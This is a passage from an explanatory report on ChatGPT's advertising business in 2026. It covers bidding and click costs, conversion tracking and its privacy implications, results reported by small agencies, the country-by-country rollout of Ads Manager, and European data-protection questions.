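| Blaikie's campaign aimed at businesses | About 7,000 Canadian dollars | $9.29, possibly in Canadian dollars |
| Synter, across several countries | $4,429 | $9.89 |

Synter's average price per click varied widely by country. It paid $5.10 in the United Kingdom, $10.62 in the United States, $17.59 in Australia and $22.89 in New Zealand, though it bought far fewer clicks in the last two.

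A maximum bid caps the price of a click, so Synter's average of $9.89 per click means it bid well above the suggested range, let OpenAI set its bids, or paid by the impression and got few clicks.

These few campaigns can't establish a normal price, because their owners chose to publish the results and were selling different things to different people. They do show how uncertain a small advertiser's costs are. With the minimum budget of $175 a week, a business would get about 101 clicks at $1.72 each but only 16 at Synter's US price.

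An advertiser also cannot easily find out why its price has changed. Google Ads has a report called Auction Insights that compares an advertiser with its competitors, but Ads Manager has no equivalent. If the fence supplier's price per click rises from $3 to $5, a new competitor may have arrived, the system may be matching the ad with different conversations, or its estimate of the ad's relevance may have fallen.

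The supply of ad space has also been unstable. TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Geo Exclusions, and Bulk API* reported that the share of ChatGPT replies in the United States with ads reached 26.5% in late May, fell to 0.05% in mid-June and was above 51% by early July. The measured share depends heavily on which prompts someone tests, but swings that large would change how many auctions there were to win, so a price from one of those weeks may be a poor guide to the next week's price.

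### Conversion-optimized bidding

A campaign that aims for clicks may attract people who browse but rarely buy. The "Conversions" objective addresses this with conversion-optimized bidding, often called oCPC.

PPC Land says OpenAI began offering it on June 5 to accounts that were reporting at least one type of conversion by June 1. TechWyse covered it as new in late July, after OpenAI announced it in an email to advertisers. OpenAI seems to have started with a limited group and widened access later.

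The advertiser chooses one action and sets a Bid Cap, the most it is willing to bid for a conversion. According to OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, the system predicts how likely a conversion is and uses the prediction to calculate a bid. OpenAI hasn't published this formula either, but the textbook version multiplies the cap by the predicted chance of a conversion after a click. With a cap of $80, the fence supplier would bid $4 for a click from someone with a 5% chance of ordering and 80 cents for one from someone with a 1% chance.

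The supplier still pays by the click, so an order can cost more than the cap if OpenAI's system overestimates how many visitors will order. For example, if the system predicts that 5% will order but only 2.5% do, a supplier paying $4 a click pays $160 per order, twice the cap.

PPC Land reported that selected advertisers could pay by the action from late May. The Keyword pointed out that such pricing would shift the risk of an ad producing no action back to OpenAI. Ordinary conversion-optimized campaigns leave that risk with the advertiser.

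OpenAI later let advertisers using this objective pay by the impression instead. For those who do, its system also tries to win conversions from people who see the ad but don't click. OpenAI says on its help page that choosing clicks "will lower your conversions". The drop may be partly due to counting, since some purchases count only under impression billing. Some of those buyers might have bought without the ad.

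Small firms face another difficulty because they have few conversions, and OpenAI recommends choosing an action that happens often enough to evaluate. If the fence supplier gets five orders a month, it may do better to aim for quote requests, though some people who request quotes never buy. It has to decide before it starts, because changing the action means creating a new campaign. OpenAI doesn't recommend an amount for the Bid Cap. The campaign may not spend its whole budget, since OpenAI says the goal is better results, not simply spending the money.

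### Maximize results: automatic bids without a cost target

In August, OpenAI introduced Maximize results, an option that automatically sets and adjusts bids to get as many clicks or conversions as it can from the budget. OpenAI preselects it for eligible new ad groups, so an advertiser who doesn't want it has to switch to "Manual: Max bid".

This is convenient for a firm without an ads specialist. An owner who has never bought ads has little basis for choosing between $3 and $5, and a bid that is too low may get no impressions. The system can also react to changes in competition while the owner runs the shop. The campaign's budget still limits the total loss.

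But the budget doesn't limit the price of each click. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* says the option prioritizes the number of results and doesn't guarantee a particular cost per click, cost per conversion or return on ad spend. Suppose that in one week the fence supplier could buy 40 clicks at $3 each and five at $11 each. Maximize results could buy all 45 and use up the $175 budget. With a maximum bid of $4, the supplier would buy only the 40 cheaper clicks for $120 and have $55 left.

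The problem would be hard to see from the average price, which is $3.89 a click ($175 for 45 clicks) and looks reasonable beside OpenAI's suggested bids. But if a click is worth $3.46 to the supplier, the last five clicks cost $55 and were worth about $17. A larger budget could make this worse by buying even more expensive clicks.

PPC Land noted that Google has offered similar automatic bidding options for years. But Google's advertisers can also set a target cost per conversion, and they have much more experience of what a click should cost. PPC Land argued that OpenAI's choice of default matters most for newcomers without anyone to manage bids, who are also the least likely to know whether they are overpaying.

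Another drawback of Maximize results is that it works only with a daily budget, according to *ChatGPT ads CPC vs CPM bidding strategy* by the software vendor Lapis. An owner who wants to cap a campaign at $300 would have to either set the bids by hand or give up the total budget that enforces the cap.

An owner who can estimate what a click is worth is therefore usually better off bidding manually, at or below that amount. An owner who can't may reasonably run a short, small-budget test with Maximize results, then use the sales figures to set a maximum bid. PPC Land found no account-wide setting in OpenAI's documentation that makes manual bidding the default, so the owner has to change the option in each new ad group.

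## May to September 2026: tracking sales and what advertisers got for their money

During the trial for large brands, advertisers could see how many people had clicked a ChatGPT ad but not whether any of them had bought anything. On May 5, the day it opened Ads Manager to US businesses, OpenAI released two tools for tracking sales. The pixel is code that an advertiser adds to its website, and the Conversions API sends the same kind of information directly from the advertiser's server to OpenAI's.

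### From a click to a recorded sale

When someone clicks the fence supplier's ad, OpenAI adds a reference code to the end of the web address that opens. The pixel copies the code into a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser. If the visitor orders panels a week later in the same browser, the pixel reports the order with the code, so OpenAI can connect the order to the click. According to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, the order counts only if it matches an action the advertiser chose for the campaign and comes within a set number of days after the click.

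The website and the campaign have to use exactly the same name for an event such as a "quote request". Otherwise, Ads Manager shows zero conversions even though the pixel works, and correcting the name later doesn't recover the conversions already missed. An owner can avoid this by testing the pixel in Ads Manager's test mode before paying for clicks.

Browser settings and ad blockers can stop the pixel from reporting. The Conversions API avoids this problem because the shop's own server reports the order. It also accepts sales made by phone or in a physical store, according to OpenAI's *Conversions API*, so it could suit a plumber or a restaurant. But the business has to report each sale within seven days and supply something that links the customer to the ad, such as an email address. A business that uses both tools must give each order the same ID in both, or OpenAI may count it twice.

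### Automatic advanced matching

The reference code can't link an order to an ad click when someone clicks on a phone and orders on a laptop. For those cases, OpenAI has advanced matching, which compares customer details instead.

In the automatic version, the pixel collects details that a customer types into a form on the website, such as an email address, and turns each one into a hash before sending it. A hash is a string of characters calculated from the original text. The same email address always produces the same hash, but nobody can simply reverse the calculation to get the address. OpenAI can hash its own users' addresses in the same way and look for a match, so a hash isn't anonymous to a company that already has the address.

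OpenAI made automatic matching the default for new pixels first, then switched it on for existing ones on August 17. It told advertisers by email in the week of August 3, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Product Carousels, and Mandatory AAM Deadline* (2026). Advertisers can opt out in the pixel's settings, although the article's title calls the matching mandatory. An owner who missed the email might not know that their website sends hashed customer details to OpenAI, and OpenAI makes advertisers responsible for informing visitors and getting any consent the law requires. The pixel treats consent as given unless the website signals otherwise.

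When OpenAI can't match sales to ads using either the code or the customer details, it may estimate how many of them came from ads, based on patterns in the sales it could trace. Ads Manager's totals can include these estimates. PPC Land noted in August that OpenAI had not said what share of a total they might be, or whether advertisers could tell them apart from traced sales.

### What OpenAI receives and what the advertiser receives

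OpenAI receives the time and type of each action and the address of the website. OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel* lists what else an advertiser can send: the value of the order, the products in it, hashed names and contact details, and the customer's unhashed city and postal code. The Conversions API can add the customer's IP address. OpenAI says it does not currently use this data to personalize what individual users see, but advertisers can already opt out in case it starts.

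Advertisers receive totals, so the fence supplier might learn that a campaign brought 130 clicks and five orders, broken down by device and country, but not who the five customers were. Improvado (2026), a marketing-data company, checked OpenAI's help pages on August 25 and found no figures for age or gender. Advertisers also couldn't see how many different people had seen an ad, or how often.

The totals also depend on how long after a click the advertiser counts sales. According to OpenAI's *Measure Results*, advertisers can set this window to 7, 14 or 30 days. Switching from 7 days to 30 can raise reported conversions even if actual sales stay the same.

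A sale can also count if the customer saw the ad without clicking it and bought within a day. OpenAI introduced these "view-through" conversions in August and at first kept them out of the main total. It later added them, so a shop that compares its August report with an autumn one may see an improvement that comes entirely from the change in counting. Advertisers can turn view-through conversions off or show them in a separate column.

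OpenAI's system gives all the credit for a sale to the last ChatGPT ad that qualifies. Google reports sales separately, so if a customer clicks a ChatGPT ad on Monday and a Google ad on Thursday, both companies may claim the same order. A shop that added the two reports together would then count that order twice.

### Location targeting and customer lists

OpenAI added location targeting on May 22, down to ZIP codes for US campaigns, according to PPC Land's timeline. Windmill Strategy, an American marketing agency, could still choose only countries when it ran ads from June 22 to July 21. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) dates the feature to August, but its source was a search on ChatGPT. OpenAI probably gave the feature to some accounts before others.

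However, Ads Manager doesn't break down results by any area smaller than a country. An owner who wants to know whether Denver or Boulder brings more orders has to run a separate campaign for each city, with its own minimum budget.

Custom audiences let an advertiser upload a list of customers' email addresses or phone numbers, then show ads only to those people, keep ads away from them, or bid more or less to reach them. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* sets a minimum of 25,000 matched users for every use except keeping ads away. A list of 40,000 customers would fall 5,000 short if OpenAI could match only half of them to ChatGPT accounts.

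Few small businesses have that many customers. As of July, OpenAI blocked shorter lists from campaigns (PPC Land). Small businesses can now at least use a shorter list to avoid paying for clicks from existing customers. OpenAI advises against using custom audiences in campaigns aimed at the European Economic Area or Switzerland, where it doesn't yet personalize ads.

### Outside measurement

Advertisers who don't want to rely on OpenAI's figures can connect other companies' software to Ads Manager. OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations* covers about ten such products. Triple Whale, for example, shows ChatGPT ads alongside a shop's other advertising, and LiveRamp can pass on purchases made in stores. These products can provide a separate estimate of which ad led to a sale, but they don't audit how many times OpenAI showed an ad. Improvado found in August that no independent firm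 was checking that number.

Many small firms already have Google Analytics, which counts visits to a website. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads* help index includes instructions for connecting it. But Improvado warns that unless the advertiser adds tracking labels to the ad's web address, Google Analytics records a paid click the same way as a visit from an unpaid link in a ChatGPT answer. The advertiser then couldn't tell which visits it had paid for.

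Even with labels, an advertiser's numbers may not match OpenAI's. MediaPost reported that OpenAI counted 57 clicks on ads for Cleverly, an agency that finds sales leads for businesses, while Google Analytics recorded fewer than 20 visits. Cleverly's chief executive, Nicholas Verity, paused the campaign and wondered in a LinkedIn post whether OpenAI was counting some people twice.

More innocent explanations are that some people leave before a page loads and others refuse tracking. Daniel Johnson, who had tested the ads for a couple of clients, found that the two counts differed but "not always in the same direction", which double counting alone wouldn't produce. In one of OpenAI's own success stories, just over 70% of clicks led to recorded visits. At that rate, an advertiser paying $4 a click pays about $5.70 per recorded visit.

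### OpenAI's success stories

In its August 31 announcement, OpenAI cited an online shop that had a threefold return on ad spend over 28 days, meaning $3 in sales credited to the ads for every dollar spent on them.

OpenAI didn't name the shop, but it was probably Newegg, a large online retailer of computer parts. OpenAI's *Newegg reaches PC builders with product feed ads* gives the same return over the same number of days. Newegg also recorded a sevenfold return during a two-week sale.

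A retailer can still lose money on a threefold return. If it keeps 10 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, $100 of ads that bring in $300 of sales leave it with $30, which is $70 less than it spent. Even the sevenfold return would leave it $30 short. OpenAI doesn't give Newegg's margin in its account, though it mentions that margins in electronics can be thin. And some of the people who bought during a big annual sale would have bought without seeing an ad.

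OpenAI's other example was a technology partner that found more than 80% of the traffic from its ChatGPT ads came from new customers. This figure describes visitors and is weak evidence of sales. Every visitor Windmill Strategy got from its ChatGPT ads was new to its website, but none filled in a contact form.

OpenAI has published more detailed stories about two software companies:

- Stream, which sells chat and video tools to app developers, spent about $10,000 between June 5 and August 5 and reported a return of roughly two to one (OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*). None of the other channels it tested with similar budgets produced a solid return.
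- Jotform, which makes online forms, found that more than 10% of clicks led to a sign-up, at about 30% less per sign-up than search ads (OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook*).

Stream's test is the more informative because it has a budget, dates and a comparison, but it compared ChatGPT ads with weak channels, where fewer than one click in ten became a visit to Stream's website. Jotform has more than 40 million users, so people may have clicked its ads because they already knew the name.

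OpenAI chose all these cases, and with so many advertisers, it could find several with good results even if most were losing money. The cases show that some companies are satisfied, but not how common that is or whether a business without Newegg's reputation could expect similar results.

### What smaller advertisers reported

Several days before OpenAI's announcement, agencies including Cleverly were complaining on LinkedIn that their ChatGPT ads weren't working, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Another agency, Choice OMG in Edmonton, Canada, ran three small campaigns in June. Its managing director, Peter Jaffray, told MediaPost that the visitors seemed to be real people but none was interested enough to buy.

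Three other agencies published accounts of ads they bought for themselves. *ChatGPT Ads* (Brown, 2026) describes a test by Workshop Digital. *Our First 30 Days with ChatGPT Ads* (Shomo) covers Windmill Strategy's first month, and *Should You Advertise on ChatGPT?* (LeClear, 2026) reports on about two weeks of ads for Grow My Ads, an agency that manages Google campaigns.

| Advertiser | Spending | Clicks | Average cost per click | Result |
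|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop Digital | $2,319 | 739 | $3.14 | No qualified leads |
| Windmill Strategy | $1,470 | 259 | $5.68 | No forms submitted |
| Grow My Ads | About $1,200 | 92 | $13 | No conversions |
| Choice OMG | $415 | 60 | About $7 | No buyers |
| Cleverly | Not given | 57 | Not given | No conversions |

The smaller tests had too few clicks to prove much. If 2% of visitors would normally buy, an advertiser would have about a 30% chance of getting no sales from 60 clicks and a 16% chance from 92. The chance falls to about 0.5% with 259 clicks and is close to zero with 739. Bad luck could therefore explain Choice OMG's result, but probably not Windmill Strategy's or Workshop Digital's.

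These five advertisers are also unusual, as at least three sold marketing services to other businesses. Like SE Ranking, they may have missed their most likely customers because those people had ad-free plans. LeClear thought the ads might work better for shops selling to consumers. But no named shop, restaurant or tradesperson appears to have published its spending, clicks and sales together, so the small businesses OpenAI most wants to attract have almost no results from similar firms to judge by.

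Workshop Digital's ChatGPT clicks cost less than half the $6.76 per click it paid on Google, but they brought no qualified leads, while Google brought two. Brown doesn't give the number of Google clicks, so the two results are hard to compare. Context hints built from specific keywords drew clicks on 1.2% of impressions, against 0.9% for broader hints phrased like a conversation. Each kind got about 35,000 impressions, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI recommends describing the customer's situation rather than listing keywords, but this result suggests that being specific may matter more than sounding like a conversation.

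### How many clicks have to become sales

The following calculation is an illustration, not any firm's result. At $4 a click, a hundred clicks cost $400. If two of the hundred visitors buy something, each sale has cost $200 in advertising. A firm that earns $40 on a sale loses $160 each time. To break even, it needs ten purchases per hundred clicks:

purchases needed per hundred clicks = 100 × cost per click ÷ earnings per sale

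The table applies this formula to some of the prices advertisers actually paid.

| Cost per click | Purchases needed if a sale earns $40 | Purchases needed if a sale earns $200 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.72 (largest publicly known account) | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| $3.14 (Workshop Digital) | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| $4 (illustration) | 10 | 2 |
| $5.68 (Windmill Strategy) | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| $13 (Grow My Ads) | 32.5 | 6.5 |

Two purchases per hundred clicks is a realistic assumption. Media Shower, a marketing company, reports that the ad agency Q1Media paid about $5 a click across its own campaigns, and that about 2% of those clicks led to a conversion. Each conversion therefore cost about $250.

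At that conversion rate, a click is worth 80 cents to the firm earning $40 a sale. The firm would have trouble buying clicks at that price, since LeClear found a warning in Ads Manager that a bid of $2.99 might not get the ad shown.

Repeat customers can change the answer. If a coffee roaster earns $40 on each order and a typical new customer orders five times, that customer is worth $200, and two purchases per hundred clicks are enough. But the roaster pays for the clicks months before it earns most of that money, and Ads Manager, even at its longest window, won't count orders placed more than 30 days after the click.

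### Comparisons with Google search ads

The working paper by Kaiser and Schulze, the source of the $1.72 price, has broader evidence. Rijo reported in November that shops made 89 cents in sales per visit from ChatGPT ads, compared with $2.45 per visit from Google search ads. A ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents to match Google's return.

At $1.72 a click, 89 cents in sales per visit works out to 52 cents in sales for every dollar spent on ads, before subtracting the cost of the goods. That calculation combines many shops' sales with one account's price, so it can't show what a typical shop earned. Southern (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* that the return per dollar is an estimate. The gap in sales per visit is firmer evidence, but it is also an average. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* that most of the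 advertisers saw no sales from ChatGPT ad visits.

Criteo, which sells ChatGPT ads, has reported much better results. It told advertisers that visitors referred by AI were nearly twice as likely to buy as those from traditional search in retail categories such as consumer electronics, PPC Land reported in June. Criteo's figures and the working paper's averages probably cover different shops and visitors. If both held for the same shops, ChatGPT's buyers would have to spend less than a fifth as much per order as Google's. Criteo's figures come from its own clients, and "referred by AI" could include people who followed an unpaid link.

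### What larger buyers wanted from OpenAI

In early September, AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* asked agencies and other buyers what would persuade them to spend more, and the main answer was better measurement. Victor Batista of the agency Jellyfish wanted data on competitors so that clients could judge their own results. Rajeev Nair, co-founder of the measurement company Lifesight, called the platform "very rudimentary" because its conversion tracking and choice of audiences were limited. Scott Ensign of Butler/Till complained that the instructions for context hints were little more than a warning not to enter keywords.

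These buyers mostly work for larger clients, who can afford to treat the ads as an experiment. Several of the buyers still thought it was worth starting early. Monica Shukla of the agency Mile Marker said ads in conversations had been bringing brands more sales, but AdExchanger's article gives no figures. Nair expected ChatGPT ads to stay in "test" budgets until Lifesight had about six months of data. His company had found that people who researched a brand in ChatGPT, without seeing an ad, sometimes visited its website weeks or months later. If ads work the same way, short tests like those of the small agencies would miss part of the benefit.

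OpenAI declined to tell AdExchanger what measurement tools it planned to add.

### Sales that would not have happened without the ad

All the sales figures so far count people who saw or clicked an ad and then bought something, including those who would have bought it anyway. To find out how many sales the ads caused, an advertiser has to compare customers who could see the ads with similar customers who couldn't.

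BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* explains that location targeting makes such a test possible. Suppose a retailer splits the country into two groups of regions that each normally produce 2,000 orders a month. It spends $10,000 on ChatGPT ads in the first group and nothing in the second. Orders rise to 2,300 in the first and 2,100 in the second. Since orders rose by 100 without ads, the ads caused about 200 of the first group's 300 extra orders, at $50 each. Ads Manager might have credited the ads with more or fewer orders.

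No advertiser or researcher appears to have published a test of this kind for ChatGPT ads. OpenAI had no tool for running one when Improvado checked in August, so advertisers had to design their own tests.

The closest thing to a result comes from INCRMNTAL, one of OpenAI's measurement partners, which uses a statistical model to estimate how many customer actions ads caused. Over 30 days, its index of cost per additional action was 91 for OpenAI and 101 for Google, where lower is better. But by the usual method of crediting ads, OpenAI's cost $142.68 per sign-up or app install, compared with $38.76 for search ads. INCRMNTAL's explanation is that people who come from ChatGPT are more likely to do what the advertiser wants.

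That is plausible, but the estimate depends on the model, and INCRMNTAL sells the software that produced it. The estimate covers about $1 million of spending on OpenAI's ads, compared with $27 million on Google's by the same advertisers. INCRMNTAL itself called the OpenAI sample "tiny". A controlled test is still needed to confirm a ten-point difference based on so little data.

A small firm can't easily run that test itself. If the fence supplier gets 50 orders a month and splits its territory in half, each half has about 25. Ads that raised orders by 10% in one half would add two or three a month, but orders in each half would normally vary by about five from month to month. The supplier would need years of results to tell the ads' effect from chance.

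## August 2026: direct buying opens in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa

In late July, businesses in seven countries could buy ChatGPT ads through Ads Manager, according to OpenAI's *Ads Manager Availability*. By September 2, the number of countries had risen to 52. Most of the new countries were added on August 31, when OpenAI opened the tool in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa.

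### When ads arrived and when businesses could buy them directly

OpenAI usually began showing ads in a country before it let local businesses use Ads Manager. In between, advertisers had to go through OpenAI's sales team, an agency or a technology partner. The table gives both dates for each market, all in 2026.

| Market | Ads first appeared | Ads Manager opened to local businesses |
|---|---|---|
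| United States | February 9 | May 5 |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | April 16–17 | By mid-June |
| United Kingdom | June 6 | June 22 |
| Japan, South Korea | June 22 | Between June 24 and July 2 |
| Brazil, Mexico | By August 11 | Between late July and September 2 |
| 31 European markets | August 24 | August 31 |
| India | August 27 | August 31 |
| Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Morocco, Oman, Qatar, Tunisia | No known date | August 31 |
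| Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | No known date | Between September 2 and 24 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam | September 23 | September 23 |
| 26 more countries, including 14 in Latin America | October 21 | Not stated |

The Keyword (2026) took the April dates from OpenAI's release notes. For several later launches, the main announcement was a LinkedIn post by Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president of monetization, and reports don't always agree on the dates:

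- PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads go live in Japan and South Korea* (2026) reported on June 22 that ads had started in those countries and that Ads Manager had opened in the UK. The site later gave July 12 for both events, but OpenAI already listed the UK as open on June 24.
- Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 32 ChatGPT ad markets in 5 days*, dates the start in Brazil and Mexico to August 17. However, OpenAI wrote on August 11 that ads had launched in both.
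- Rijo gives August 29 for India, while exchange4media's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in India* (2026) reported the launch on August 27. Shomair wrote that OpenAI had added Europe and India "in just five days", which fits the earlier date better, because August 24 to 29 is six days.

The wait between ads first appearing in a market and businesses there being able to buy them directly got much shorter over the year. It was 85 days in the United States, 16 in Britain, seven in Europe, about four in India, and zero in Southeast Asia and Taiwan.

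OpenAI considered more than audience size when it chose its early markets. Claire Holubowsky of the research firm Enders Analysis told Digiday in May that the UK, Japan and Brazil had relatively high online ad spending as well as large ChatGPT audiences.

### What opened on August 31

OpenAI announced the opening in the same post as its $1 billion run rate, and said that access would start later that day.

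Ads had been running in Europe for a week. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) had announced 31 markets on August 18 and said Ads Manager would follow "later this summer". It named only nine of them. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads hit Europe on Monday, but not the personalized kind* identified the rest from OpenAI's help pages. The 31 markets were the 27 members of the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

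During that first week, European advertisers could buy through six agency groups: Publicis, Omnicom, WPP, Havas, Dentsu and MediaPlus (*OpenAI's ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*, Digiday). They could also buy through OpenAI's sales team or its technology partners. Small businesses are unlikely to be clients of these agencies, so in practice the ads were for bigger companies.

From August 31, the bakery could sign up for OpenAI's ad-buying tool itself. According to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026), OpenAI opened the tool, still in beta, to "eligible" advertisers in the same 31 markets. OpenAI's ad rules are stricter outside the United States, so a lawyer in Lyon still can't buy ChatGPT ads, and a dentist there generally can't.

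European companies could still buy through agencies and technology partners if they preferred. OpenAI said it had more than 50 technology and measurement partners by then.

In India, WPP and Omnicom were the first agency partners, and more than 50 brands were due to start advertising in launch week, exchange4media reported. The agency partnerships weren't exclusive. India was an attractive market for OpenAI because its weekly users there had doubled in a year, and WPP Media expected Indian advertisers to spend 2.02 trillion rupees in 2026, 68% of it on digital ads.

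OpenAI first told Indian businesses that Ads Manager would open on September 4. The Indian marketing agency upGrowth, which uses the tool, still gives that date. But OpenAI's August 31 announcement included India, and its September 2 list marked the country as available. OpenAI may have opened the tool earlier than planned or given businesses access over several days.

OpenAI gave the fewest details about the Middle East and North Africa, and didn't name the countries. tbreak, which covers technology for readers in the United Arab Emirates, took the announcement to include the UAE but noted that OpenAI gave no launch date there. However, OpenAI's September 2 list included 11 countries from the region, but not the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Israel, which are among the region's largest economies.

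Those three and Turkey joined within about three weeks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries*, counted 63 countries on OpenAI's list on September 24. The 52 earlier countries and the seven new Asian markets make only 59, so the other four must have been on the list by then. A copy of the list from October 1 includes all four.

### Why OpenAI had two country counts

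OpenAI said on August 31 that ads were available in "over 40 countries", and two days later it listed 52 countries for Ads Manager. The numbers differ because the first covers where ads ran and the second covers where the businesses buying them were based.

Ads were running in nine countries before the last week of August. The 31 European markets and India brought the total to 41, which matches "over 40". Dave Dugan, OpenAI's head of ad sales, gave a similar number, 40, in a LinkedIn post (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). Adding the 11 countries in the Middle East and North Africa gives 52.

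Ads were therefore probably not running in those 11 countries on August 31. If they had been, OpenAI could have said "over 50".

OpenAI now says that the legal entity that advertises and gets the bill must be based in one of the listed countries. The rule doesn't cover where the ads appear. A hotel registered in Morocco could open an account to reach people in France planning a holiday. In September, a clothing shop registered in Chile couldn't open an account to reach people in Mexico, where ads were running, because Chile wasn't on the list.

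A business whose customers all live nearby, such as a plumber in Casablanca, gains nothing from an Ads Manager account if nobody in the city sees ads in ChatGPT.

Even the hotel could have trouble if its account were one of those that can initially advertise only in their home country. OpenAI lifts that limit only after an account has spent enough on campaigns that run there. Creating a campaign or setting a large budget doesn't count. The hotel couldn't meet this requirement if ads weren't running in Morocco. OpenAI's guidance doesn't cover this case, and it isn't clear whether the restriction already applied in September.

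On September 23, OpenAI said ads were available in more than 60 countries, but Rijo found that this figure linked to the list of countries where businesses can use Ads Manager. "Available" may therefore mean only that businesses in a country can buy ads, so the figure doesn't show whether people in Egypt or Morocco had started seeing them.

### Budgets, currencies and taxes

The minimum daily budget depends on the currency in which OpenAI bills the account. OpenAI's guide to creating campaigns lists minimums in 37 currencies, including 725 rupees in India. The table shows some of these minimums and the most that a campaign on each of these budgets can spend in a week.

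| Billing currency | Minimum daily budget | Weekly maximum |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 25 | 175 |
| Euro | 15 | 105 |
| British pound | 15 | 105 |
| Indian rupee | 725 | 5,075 |
| Japanese yen | 2,500 | 17,500 |
| Brazilian real | 40 | 280 |
| UAE dirham | 65 | 455 |
| Saudi riyal | 50 | 350 |

The daily minimum is lower in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India than the $25 required in the United States. The UAE and Saudi Arabia peg their currencies to the dollar, so their minimums work out to about $17.70 and $13.33. India's is about $8 at 90 rupees to the dollar. The shop whose $300 a month paid for only 12 days of ads in the United States could advertise every day of the month in India for about $242.

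A low minimum reduces the cost of trying the ads, but not the price of each click. At $3 a click, the bottom of OpenAI's suggested range, 725 rupees a day would buy fewer than three clicks, though clicks in India may well cost less. exchange4media's *ChatGPT Ads just hit $1bn run rate* argued that Indian businesses were clearly interested and that the real question was how much they would pay.

OpenAI seems to set up billing for a market before opening it. Rijo noted that its table of minimums already included rupees on August 21, about a week before ads started in India. The table had only ten currencies at that point.

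The current table lists a local currency for only one of the 11 Middle Eastern and North African countries on the September 2 list, Qatar. Businesses in the other ten presumably have to pay in a foreign currency. If that is US dollars, an Egyptian shop has to budget at least $25 a day, about three times the minimum for an Indian shop. Its costs in pounds would also rise whenever the Egyptian pound fell against the dollar.

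According to OpenAI, the billing address and card should match the country of the business, and Ads Manager may reject a card from elsewhere. A company that wants to bill a subsidiary in another country may need a second account. Businesses can add a VAT or other tax number only to future invoices, so a European firm that wants it on every invoice needs to add it before the first charge. OpenAI doesn't currently charge Japan's consumption tax on ads billed there.

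Brazilian advertisers have their own contract. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) say that separate terms apply to customers in Brazil, wherever their ads appear.

### Privacy rules in Europe

OpenAI uses less information to choose ads for most European users than for Americans. It doesn't yet personalize ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so it doesn't choose them using past chats or saved memories. OpenAI emailed European users about this on August 15, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026), and said it would ask for their permission before personalizing ads. In late October, its campaign guide still described personalization as unavailable.

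This limit depends on the user's location, not the advertiser's. A retailer in Texas can't show personalized ads to people in France either.

Small advertisers may lose less than large ones from the lack of personalization. Without it, the match between an ad and a conversation depends mostly on the context hints, the ad's text and the landing page, which a small firm can write as well as anyone.

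The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. In *ChatGPT-Werbung*, Cornelißen (2026) found two in OpenAI's European privacy policy. OpenAI will rely on consent for personalized ads, so it must ask users first and they can change their minds later. For generic ads, it relies on "legitimate interest", meaning it believes it has a good enough reason to use the data without asking.

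Meta's experience helps explain why OpenAI chose to rely on users' consent for personalized ads. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* recounts how Meta first argued that targeted ads were part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected this argument and fined Meta €390 million in January 2023. Meta then tried legitimate interest, but regulators ruled that out too after a judgment by the EU's top court, which left consent as the only option.

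Those decisions don't settle whether OpenAI's generic ads are lawful. Meta built profiles of people's behavior over time, whereas OpenAI's generic ads depend on the current conversation. This is closer to a newspaper putting a luggage ad beside a travel article. But a conversation with ChatGPT might reveal that the user is getting divorced, which a newspaper can't tell from someone reading an article about divorce. OpenAI reduces this problem by keeping ads out of many sensitive conversations, but doesn't remove it.

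A second legal question is whether users have a real choice. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, found that large platforms usually don't get valid consent when they make users either accept tracking or pay. It recommended offering a free version without behavioral advertising. OpenAI's plan fits that advice fairly well, since people who refuse personalized ads would still get ChatGPT free, with generic ads.

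Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that people who didn't want any ads might feel pressured to pay. Her objection is most convincing for Go subscribers, who already pay. PPC Land questioned whether regulators would accept the reduced, ad-free version of the Free plan as a real alternative.

No European regulator appears to have acted against ChatGPT's ads by early December, and no privacy group appears to have filed a formal complaint. On August 25, the campaigner Jan Penfrat quoted OpenAI's European announcement on Mastodon and added the hashtag "SurveillanceAds" (Penfrat, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission would lead on any GDPR complaint because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. Notebookcheck pointed out at launch that users had nothing to consent to yet. A dispute about consent is more likely if OpenAI starts asking for it.

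According to PPC Land, whether automatic advanced matching is legal in Europe depends on the consent customers give on the advertiser's website. The pixel assumes consent by default, so a shop in the EU needs to connect the pixel to its consent banner or turn the matching off.

### More than 60 countries in September and 89 in October

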